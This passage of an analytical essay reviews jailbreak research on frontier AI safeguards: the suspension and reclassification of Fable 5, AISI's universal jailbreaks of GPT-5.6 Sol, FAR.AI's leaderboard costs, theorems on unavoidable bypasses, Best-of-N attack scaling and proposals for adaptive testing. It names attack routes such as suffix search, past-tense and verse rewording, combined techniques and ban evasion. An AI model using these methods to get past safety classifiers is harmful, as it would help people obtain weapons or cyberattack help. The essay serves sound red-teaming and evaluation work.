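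The main disagreement, as that last remark suggests, is over whether the danger lies in everything Mythos 5 can do. If it does, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 can write the same piece of exploit code. The worry is that someone who has found one way past the safeguards may get much further with it. This is reasonable when officials have hours to decide, but it depends on evidence that the technique did lead further, and the government's public statements contain little. The letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks", an export-control term for goods reaching people or uses they shouldn't. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same term when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

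Members of Congress also had questions about the order. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 18 June 2026) called it a significant new use of export-control powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

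Amazon has disclosed even less. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about potential security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon first took its findings to Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. Its decision to report the findings anyway suggests that somebody there took them seriously, but doesn't show that they were correct.

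On the public evidence, Amazon's researchers demonstrated little harm, and how much further their technique could have gone is unknown. Anthropic's later decisions suggest that it really did consider most of the behaviour acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the next version can search for software vulnerabilities without a bypass, although the safeguards still block exploit development.

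### A score of 99%

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

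The 99% is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. A classifier that blocked every request to check code for flaws would stop the technique every time, but it would be useless to programmers. The more harmless work the new classifier blocks, the less its 99% shows about its ability to recognise misuse.

The score also comes from a static evaluation of one known technique. It shows that the patch works on what Amazon reported, which a developer should check before restoring access. It doesn't show what happens when someone who has encountered the new classifier looks for a way around it. In the Purple Problem, retrained models withstood every new suffix of a familiar kind but failed almost every time after a fresh search. Anthropic's classifier may do better because it targets a behaviour instead of particular wording, so it might also catch reworded requests. But Anthropic has given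 no figure for those.

Even the remaining 1% is difficult to translate into risk. An attacker who can keep trying will probably get through eventually, but a cyberattack takes many steps, so one success would rarely be enough. The attempts are probably not independent, because prompts that get past a classifier tend to have something in common, and an attacker who works out what it is can use it at every step. Ten successes in a row are therefore probably more likely than $0.01^{10}$, the practically zero probability they would have if each attempt had an independent 1% chance.

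### AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

Eight days after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI trained Sol to refuse harmful requests. As Sol writes, new classifiers read its internal activations and pause the answer for a further check if they detect signs of harm. A fast classifier also picks out messages on sensitive topics and passes them to a separate reasoning model, which compares the answer with OpenAI's written policy and can block it. Other systems check for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and may restrict or ban the account.

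When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer layers of defence, the model was about as easy to jailbreak as its recent predecessors, so any gain in security must come mostly from those layers. They were weaker for cyber than for biology. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test sets, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases.

OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% with the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. The disguises that attackers used against Anthropic's classifiers had made Claude much worse at science questions, but defenders can't count on a similar loss of ability here. With blocking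 on, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after further fixes.

OpenAI's 0%, like Anthropic's 99%, covers one known attack. But OpenAI's measure is more informative because it counts completed tasks, each of which may take hundreds of interactions with software tools. A success on CyberGym therefore means the attacker got past all the safeguards for long enough to do something useful.

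AISI had more success against Sol's safeguards. It tested them in several rounds, with OpenAI improving them after each, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch. Some worked for long autonomous tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks didn't appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. This account comes from OpenAI, which had no reason to make the result look worse than it was. It omits the number of jailbreaks and the share of requests on which one had to work to count as universal.

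OpenAI replies that it has worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, though AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI also points out that AISI had "grey-box" access, meaning its testers could see part of the defence's inner workings. They could read the reasoning of the model that checks answers, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time.

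A real attacker would not have this special access, so "within hours" probably underestimates the time they would need. The access only made existing weaknesses quicker to find. Ordinary users also get some feedback, because they can tell when the system has blocked an answer. AISI's earlier search against Constitutional Classifiers worked without a view of the defence's internals, but it needed about 660,000 queries and accounts exempt from bans. Without grey-box access, an attacker on Sol would presumably need more queries and might have accounts banned.

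OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that the effort required grows exponentially if every turn needs its own jailbreak. This is a good reason to worry less about narrow jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to the jailbreaks AISI found for long tasks, because those kept working from one turn to the next.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks

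FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, got a very different result for Sol in July. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest add something to the request, such as a persona, a text encoding or a scripted follow-up message.

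There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team generated 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. Each attack was a single message to the model, sometimes with scripted follow-ups that did not depend on the model's replies.

The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. The team tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests per domain by the same rule, then ran those that passed on the full 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

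| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. None were universal against Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

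The judging was strict, perhaps too strict. An attack counted as successful only if three automated evaluators classified the answer as compliant, on topic and containing enough of the expected harmful details. People checked 600 answers and found that the evaluators had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the evaluators missed jailbreaks at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just above the threshold.

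Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Some of that apparent strength may come from the evaluators, because they missed a third of successes in biology, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% and fail. The evaluators can't account for all of it, because ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol. The people who checked the evaluators also read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of the two models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the end found no real jailbreaks.

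### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is FAR.AI's total spending on random search against the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants only one universal jailbreak, screens candidates on a few requests, and stops at the first that passes the full test. The estimate for Grok 4.5 is $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and excludes biology, where they found no universal jailbreaks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is $307 to $581.

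FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower figures, including $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber. That seems to be an average of the same kind as the $58, since the estimate for a single jailbreak in cyber is $206. FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because it records no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the cost of an attack.

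The $14,000 figure for the other two models has a different basis. If a share $u$ of all random combinations were universal, the chance of finding none among 1,000 would be $(1-u)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$u \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations are universal. With over 100 million combinations, 0.3% would still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, so finding none shows that they are rare but doesn't rule them out. FAR.AI also expresses this limit as an amount of money.

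The dollar figure is rough. Screening candidates before the full test cuts the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to between about a fifth and an eleventh of the cost of fully testing every candidate. For Fable 5 and Sol, the reported bound is about $14,200 with or without screening, although an attacker who could discard bad candidates cheaply ought to save money there too.

### Two results for the same model

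AISI found universal jailbreaks in Sol every time it looked for them, while FAR.AI found none in 1,500 attempts. The most likely reason is that AISI's testers could see why an attempt had failed and change it, whereas FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out any method that repeatedly queries a model and adjusts to its answers, because running such methods at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

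AISI also tested versions of Sol from before the launch, while FAR.AI tested the released model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. Those fixes might have made the released model much harder to jailbreak. The results for GPT-5.5 differed in a similar way. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. FAR.AI's attacks later found no universal jailbreak, but OpenAI had updated the model's safeguards in between, so fixes could explain that difference too. Still, AISI kept finding jailbreaks in Sol after each round of improvements, so it is doubtful that the last round eliminated them.

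The tasks also differed. FAR.AI scored written answers in a chat, while AISI's jailbreaks also worked in long tasks where the model uses tools. FAR.AI's test couldn't have detected an attack that depends on many steps. The universal jailbreaks attributed to AISI all involved cybersecurity, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's results for chemical or biological weapons.

A useful next test would give AISI's testers the released version of Sol and only an ordinary account. If they still found universal jailbreaks, grey-box access and the early versions would be much weaker explanations. No such test has been reported. Until one is, the FAR.AI and AISI results give good reason to expect that someone who copies and recombines public jailbreaks will have far more trouble with Sol than with Grok 4.5, but that a skilled team can still jailbreak Sol.

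The evidence doesn't show that Fable 5 is more secure than Sol. AISI also attacked Fable 5, and Anthropic reported on 30 June that no universal jailbreak had been found. But Anthropic hasn't said how long AISI spent on Fable 5 or how much of the defence it could see. FAR.AI's test can't separate the two models because both scored zero. It also ran after the repair, when Fable 5's cyber classifiers were stricter than at launch.

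### Newer versions

These results are already partly out of date. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) describes a change that cut biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now allows searches for vulnerabilities. A classifier can become more permissive without becoming easier to fool if it gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But FAR.AI tested Fable 5 before either change, so its zeros can't show whether the changed safeguards are easier to fool.

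The only later comparison that includes these models' successors comes from F5, which sells security products. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scores 93.3 and Fable 5.1 scores 92.3 for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, reversing the order of the previous versions in FAR.AI's test. Grok may have improved a great deal in two releases. The order may also differ because F5 tests common attacks, while FAR.AI tested whether one method could unlock most of the requests in a dangerous domain.

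## What the cases share and where they differ

Attackers got past at least part of the defence in all six cases, but the effort they needed varied greatly. The table shows what the developers fitted each defence to, how attackers got round it, and how defenders responded.

| Case | What the developers fitted the defence to | Route round it | Attacker's access | Known cost | Defenders' next move |
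|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models of 2023 | Example requests and human preferences | GCG suffix search | Weights of open models; text only for transferred suffixes | About 256,000 queries for one suffix | Perplexity filters, SmoothLLM |
| Refusal training | Undisclosed refusal data, apparently short of unusual wordings | Past tense, Base64, verse | Text only | 1 to 20 attempts per request for past tense and verse | Refusals for the missing wording |
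| R2D2 and circuit breakers | GCG suffixes (R2D2); harmful answers (circuit breakers) | Prompts with a new structure; human conversation | Output probabilities, or chat only | 13 to 17 minutes on average for a successful human attack | After R2D2, training on harmful answers instead of attacks |
| Twelve published defences | Mostly fixed or weak attacks | Automated search, reinforcement learning, people | Outputs and often scores, with the design known | Median of 13 to 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training on attacks found by search; rules outside the model |
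| Constitutional Classifiers | Synthetic requests and answers based on a written list | Combined techniques, disguised answers, automated search | Text only; AISI's accounts exempt from bans | 33 hours or more per person; $330 and 660,000 queries for AISI's search | A classifier that reads prompt and answer together; monitoring across queries |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber requests plus a safety margin (Fable 5); a written policy (Sol) | Amazon's prompts (Fable 5); AISI's universal jailbreaks (Sol) | Undisclosed for Amazon; grey-box for AISI | Often a few hours for AISI | A new classifier; fixes for the reported jailbreaks |

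The figures for attack effort are in different units and mostly leave out the work of inventing the attack, so they can't be used to rank the defences. People draw two conclusions from cases like these. One is that some bypass always exists, so a developer can only patch the ones that come to light. The other is that the effort needed to find a bypass is what matters, and that developers can increase it.

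### The argument that a bypass always exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for the pessimistic view. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone types a prompt. Safety training can make it tiny. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have produced it. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the bad source are

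$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

Suppose that each extra sentence drawn from the bad source multiplies these odds by about $e^{\beta}$. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and any starting weight above zero eventually gives way. To state this precisely, Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) and assume that the bad source averages no better than some negative score $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. They prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and that it needs only this many sentences:

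$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about five sentences. If further training makes $\alpha$ another billion times smaller, the attacker needs only about four more. Under the theorem, making a behaviour rare therefore gives very little protection unless training removes it altogether.

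Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text to prompt the original. A few sentences were enough to make the original behave badly too. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times as high for the safety-trained model as for the pretrained one, and they conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving detailed weapons instructions.

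Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, so splitting a model into two sources requires no special assumption. The strong assumption is that the sources stay distinguishable by at least $\beta$ per sentence, however long the text gets. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and a longer answer would need new estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, but few people would use a chatbot that accepted only four sentences.

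Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording that asks for it. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only how likely each one is. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. They count a prompt as a jailbreak if it raises the total probability of harmful answers to some small threshold. The attacker may change the query but not the concept, and can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

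Now take a model at random from all those that the training might have produced. The probability that the attacker can find a jailbreak for it is at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\left(1 - \Phi(a_\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity $a_\varepsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how tightly training has packed models into the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with scattering them evenly.

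The result depends heavily on $\gamma_s$. If $1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)$ is 0.001 and $\gamma_s$ is 10, a jailbreak exists with at least 99% probability. If $\gamma_s$ is 10,000, the bound is −9, which is uninformative. Su and colleagues call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but they also say that it holds only if training hasn't concentrated models in an extremely safe area. The two sides disagree mainly about whether training can do that. The assumption about $\varepsilon$ also strongly favours the attacker, because it presumes that rewording can move the model that far in the harmful direction.

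The theory suggested a practical improvement. Preference training keeps a model close to its starting point, even on harmful prompts, where the starting model's responses are a poor target. Su and colleagues instead kept it close to the starting model's response to a safer version of the prompt. On HarmBench, the success rate, averaged over ten attacks and the plain request with no attack, fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, as judged by the benchmark's own procedure. SecPO later made nearly the same change to defend against prompt injection.

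### How far the theorems bind a whole system

Both theorems describe the output of a single model, but someone who attacks Claude or ChatGPT also faces classifiers and a company that can close accounts.

Wolf and colleagues come closest to analysing a filter when they study a system that draws $n$ answers and returns the best behaved. They prove that this lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$ sentences, or about 1.4 sentences for a thousand answers with $\beta = 5$. The theorem doesn't cover a classifier that can block every answer, because the system they study must always return one.

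The proof relies on prompts that the bad source would be far more likely to write than the good one, so an input classifier that estimated the ratio $P_{-}(s)/P_{+}(s)$ would flag them. Real attackers instead use verse, codes and harmless-looking fragments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of those will work.

An output classifier undermines the argument by Su and colleagues in another way, since it can make it impossible for the user to receive harmful answers. It can do this perfectly for a rule as exact as the one in the Purple Problem, so not every system has a bypass. A classifier for weapons instructions will make mistakes, and attackers will look for answers that it misses. The record of past attacks and the vagueness of harm, rather than either theorem, make it reasonable to expect that they will find some.

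The theorems also don't show how many queries it takes to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues construct the prompt by sampling from the bad source, which an attacker doesn't have, although their fine-tuned copy worked as a substitute. An attacker targeting a hosted model usually has to search by trial and error, and bans make that harder.

### Expert time per jailbreak

The best-known figures for the rising effort needed to jailbreak models come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI's experts attacked two models released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. Finding one took 10 minutes for the older model, which complied with 98% of requests, and over seven hours for the newer model, which complied with 89%. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in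 effort. It says that its jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The increase is real, but it comes from a comparison of only two unnamed models in one of the most heavily defended domains. The UK AI Security Institute published three other comparisons, which show how much the result depends on the choice of model and request.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
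|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that the 10-minute attack used a publicly known method, so its time leaves out the work of discovering that method. The seven-hour attack was new, but if someone published it, the next attacker might also need only minutes, at least until the developer patched the model.

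Davies and the AISI report both attribute the gains to investment in safeguards, not to more intelligent models. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and says defenders are far from solving the problem.

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Fable 5 may be the first exception. AISI's later work on GPT-5.5 and Sol again took hours, but it concerned cyber requests, so those times can't be compared with the ones for biological requests. Expert hours are also a poor measure of effort when a program does the searching, as in the automated attack AISI announced in February 2026.

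In July 2026, the gap in dollars between developers was still very large. Timm and colleagues put it at more than a hundredfold between the easiest and hardest models to jailbreak. They also compared two versions of Grok. The expert's universal jailbreaks for biology no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. As in AISI's data, a developer had strengthened its defences in one domain without much improving the rest.

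Timm and colleagues add that an attacker stopped by one model can try another. Raising the cost of jailbreaking Sol does little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok for $58. It matters much more for abilities that only the best-defended models have. AISI similarly argues that other developers will eventually match any given ability at lower cost, and that some will protect it badly. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay attackers' access to the ability, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

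### Success with repeated attempts

An attacker can also raise the success rate by trying more often. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 requests from HarmBench and altered each at random, for instance by scrambling letters or changing capitals. They sent new versions until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. People reviewed the answers GPT-4o had flagged and counted those with relevant information as successes, even if the information was incomplete.

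With 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single plain request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. Most successes came well before the 10,000th attempt. A hundred attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. Circuit breakers helped somewhat. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to the defended Llama model, compared with 94% of requests to an undefended one.

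Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 has $b \approx 0.28$ and would keep rising slowly, to about 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at much higher numbers of attempts, their error averaged 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

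Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers an explanation for this kind of error. In his model each request has a barrier $E$, and one random variation gets past it with probability $e^{-E}$. The barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests. The share of requests that the model still refuses after $N$ attempts is then about

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\exp\left(-N e^{-E}\right)\right]$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. An attack succeeds about once in 80 attempts on a typical request, and about once in 2,750 on a request two standard deviations harder. The easy requests succeed early, and after that the hardest ones determine the curve. On this account, the curve does not follow a fixed power law. The exponent keeps rising, so a tester who extrapolates from a few attempts will overestimate how many requests the model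 will still refuse after many more.

Biroli fitted both kinds of curve to at most 100 attempts on two Qwen models and used them to predict the share of requests on which every attempt would have failed after 10,000 tries. The power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the Qwen model and the judge. His own curve was off by a factor of 1.2 at most.

The absolute numbers are less reliable. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most experiments he added noise to the model's input vectors instead of changing the text. In a blind human check of answers from one model, only 14% of those flagged by the main automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The curve had the same shape with both judges, but nobody has tested it on a system with separate classifiers.

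*Depth, Not Breadth (2026)* adds that all such curves are meaningful only if the attempts differ, through random variation in the prompt, model or defence. It recommends counting the distinct responses to check this.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that their method may eventually jailbreak any request, which seems to support the view that a bypass always exists. But they found bypasses for one request at a time, and a successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time when they sent it again. Someone with a fifty-step project would have to repeat the search for each step. The researchers had also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasonably assuming that an attacker would do the same. A company that counts flagged requests could close an account long before its user had sent 10,000 scrambled versions of a request for a weapon.

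### Differences that seem to matter

The six cases differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate a cause. A few comparisons within individual cases are more useful.

Broad training data appears to help. Circuit breakers withstood unfamiliar attacks better than R2D2 did. Anthropic's classifiers generally became more robust as their training data grew, though combinations of familiar techniques could still defeat them.

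The evidence for separate classifiers is stronger, because safety training without them did little to stop attacks on Claude or Sol. Yet the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed badly. Those filters had to detect planted instructions, which can look like ordinary text, whereas an output classifier for weapons can look for the dangerous content itself. This suggests that a classifier's value depends heavily on whether the forbidden material is recognisable.

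Query limits should greatly hinder automated searches and random variations but barely affect someone who copies a finished jailbreak. None of the tests in the six cases measured how much protection bans add, so the evidence that they help comes mostly from calculations.

An attacker who has a copy of the weights avoids most of these obstacles. The attacker can switch off separate classifiers, remove the refusal training cheaply and search for as long as they like without risking an account, and the developer can't patch their copy. AISI's 20-minute figure for open-weight models is consistent with this, although some closed models took almost as little time to break. One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This tries to eliminate the bad behaviour that Wolf and colleagues assume always remains in the model. AISI reports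 early evidence that it can work without damaging harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precisely developers can target what they remove.

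## What an adaptive evaluation has to cover

Every test in the six cases left out something that a real attacker would have or would face. For instance, FAR.AI's attacks didn't adapt to the models, and AISI ran its automated search on accounts that were exempt from bans. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), half of whom worked at AISI, set out a fuller test for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their plan is a proposal with no results from a real model, and the failures in the six cases suggest some additions to it.

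### A stated attacker and budget

Testers start with a threat model, which determines much of what the test has to cover. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This novice could buy a jailbreak on a black market or copy one from a forum, so testers need to be able to do the same. A novice probably couldn't steal a company's weights, so a test of a hosted model can leave out white-box attacks. If the weights are public, testers have to include those attacks and attempts to remove the safety training.

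The budget should cover hours, money, queries and accounts, and the tester should report how much of each the attacks used. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether testers who found no jailbreak spent an afternoon looking or a year.

The tester also needs harmful requests that represent what the attacker is trying to do. Existing collections can be poor for this purpose. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that about 5% of the prompts in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions, so a weakness on that one subject is counted many times.

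A request that is harmful only because of its stated purpose becomes an ordinary question once the purpose is removed, and a model may answer it without any failure of its safeguards. Timm and colleagues give the example of asking how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd. To avoid this problem, they wrote half of their requests so that the technical content itself was harmful, and two outside experts rated each one. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the same facts have more legitimate uses.

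### Testers who know the defence

Kerckhoffs' principle applies here too. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have at least as much access and information as attackers will have. For example, if a company plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, the testers need that description beforehand. Testers can send any input, use other AI models and start with whichever requests look easiest.

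Skilled testers may still not try very hard. Someone who owns shares in the company could lose money if a successful attack delays a launch, so Clymer and colleagues exclude testers with equity. They would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, pay bounty participants only for success, and drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. The threat of being dropped might discourage contractors from spending weeks on an unusual idea that could fail, and such ideas are among the most valuable a tester can contribute.

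The developer also has to decide how much to tell testers about whether an answer is right. The most realistic option is to tell them nothing in advance and penalise wrong submissions, since a real attacker who followed bad instructions would lose time. Clymer and colleagues are more generous and let testers resubmit every five minutes without penalty. A third option is to give testers the right answers from the start, since those who attack the same requests month after month will learn them anyway. If testers get more help, their failure is stronger evidence that the defences work, but their success is weaker evidence that a real attacker would succeed.

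### Several kinds of attack

No single attack worked on every model that Andriushchenko and colleagues broke in 2024, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. A tester should at least try an automated search that uses feedback from the target, many attempts with random variations, combinations of public techniques, and human attackers with time to spend. Human attackers are expensive, but they broke Cygnet on 70% of behaviours after six automated attacks had succeeded on none.

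The evaluation should also vary the form of the request within each kind of attack. Requests in the past tense or in verse got through when plain requests didn't, and models can become less safe over a long conversation. Other languages matter both for attacks and for false alarms. One perplexity filter, for example, blocked 69% of HarmBench requests in Finnish.

An attack can also arrive outside the user's latest message. Timm and colleagues list the system prompt, earlier turns (which an attacker can invent), tool definitions and results, and follow-up messages. Some of their attacks turn the text into an image. A classifier that reads only the latest typed message would miss much of this. Their test used a plain chat, though, so a developer whose model can browse the web or run code needs to test it with those tools on.

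Random combinations are a reasonable place to begin. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they did best in almost the same domains as the expert's attacks (rank correlation 0.93 over ten model-domain pairs), though the expert's attacks succeeded far more often. A developer could therefore use a random sweep to decide which domains people should test first. This wouldn't work for a model like Sol, where the random attacks found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

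Timm and colleagues mostly ran models at high reasoning settings, which tend to make jailbreaks harder. This avoids exaggerating a model's weakness. A developer assessing its own product's security should also test the weakest available setting, because an attacker can choose it.

### The whole system, including its mistakes

The test should cover everything that stands between a user and a harmful answer, including classifiers, identity checks, monitoring and bans. Bans are awkward to test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest a main test in which nobody loses an account, but testers learn when they would have been banned and the developer adds time to their score. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts would estimate the time for illegal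 methods that testers can't try.

Suppose a jailbreak takes 10 hours to find and would have triggered 20 bans, and each new account takes three hours to set up. The attacker would need 70 hours in total. These numbers are invented, but AISI could have produced a similar estimate for its 660,000-query search if it had recorded when a normal account would have been banned.

The developer has to run harmless traffic through the same system, at the same settings, as the attacks. Otherwise it could measure how many attacks are stopped at a strict threshold, but report how few harmless conversations are blocked at a lenient one. The harmless sample also has to be large. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 5,000 ordinary conversations would contain only two or three wrongly blocked ones, too few to tell whether a change had doubled the rate. The developer also needs a separate sample from people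 such as chemists and security researchers, because they run into the safeguards much more often than most users.

### Testing again after a patch

A patch usually works on the attack that prompted it, so the developer learns least from testing that attack again. The developer should keep some families of attack out of the training data and use them to test the patched system. For example, after training a model to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense, the developer could test harmful requests written in the future tense and in verse. Once the developer trains on one of the test families, the testers need a new one to replace it.

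Clymer and colleagues have a similar rule. The developer may not train on the testers' queries except through patching it would also do for real users, because otherwise the safeguards would overfit to those testers. They also want the developer to measure patching itself by making several variations of a jailbreak that a tester finds, giving each to a different tester, and seeing how long the variations keep working.

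Testing continues after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks and may publish what they find. In the plan, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access once the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, and the risk took three months to cross the limit. That result depends on made-up inputs and assumes a project that takes a novice weeks or months. A month would be much too slow if someone could do serious damage within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

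### What a clean result proves

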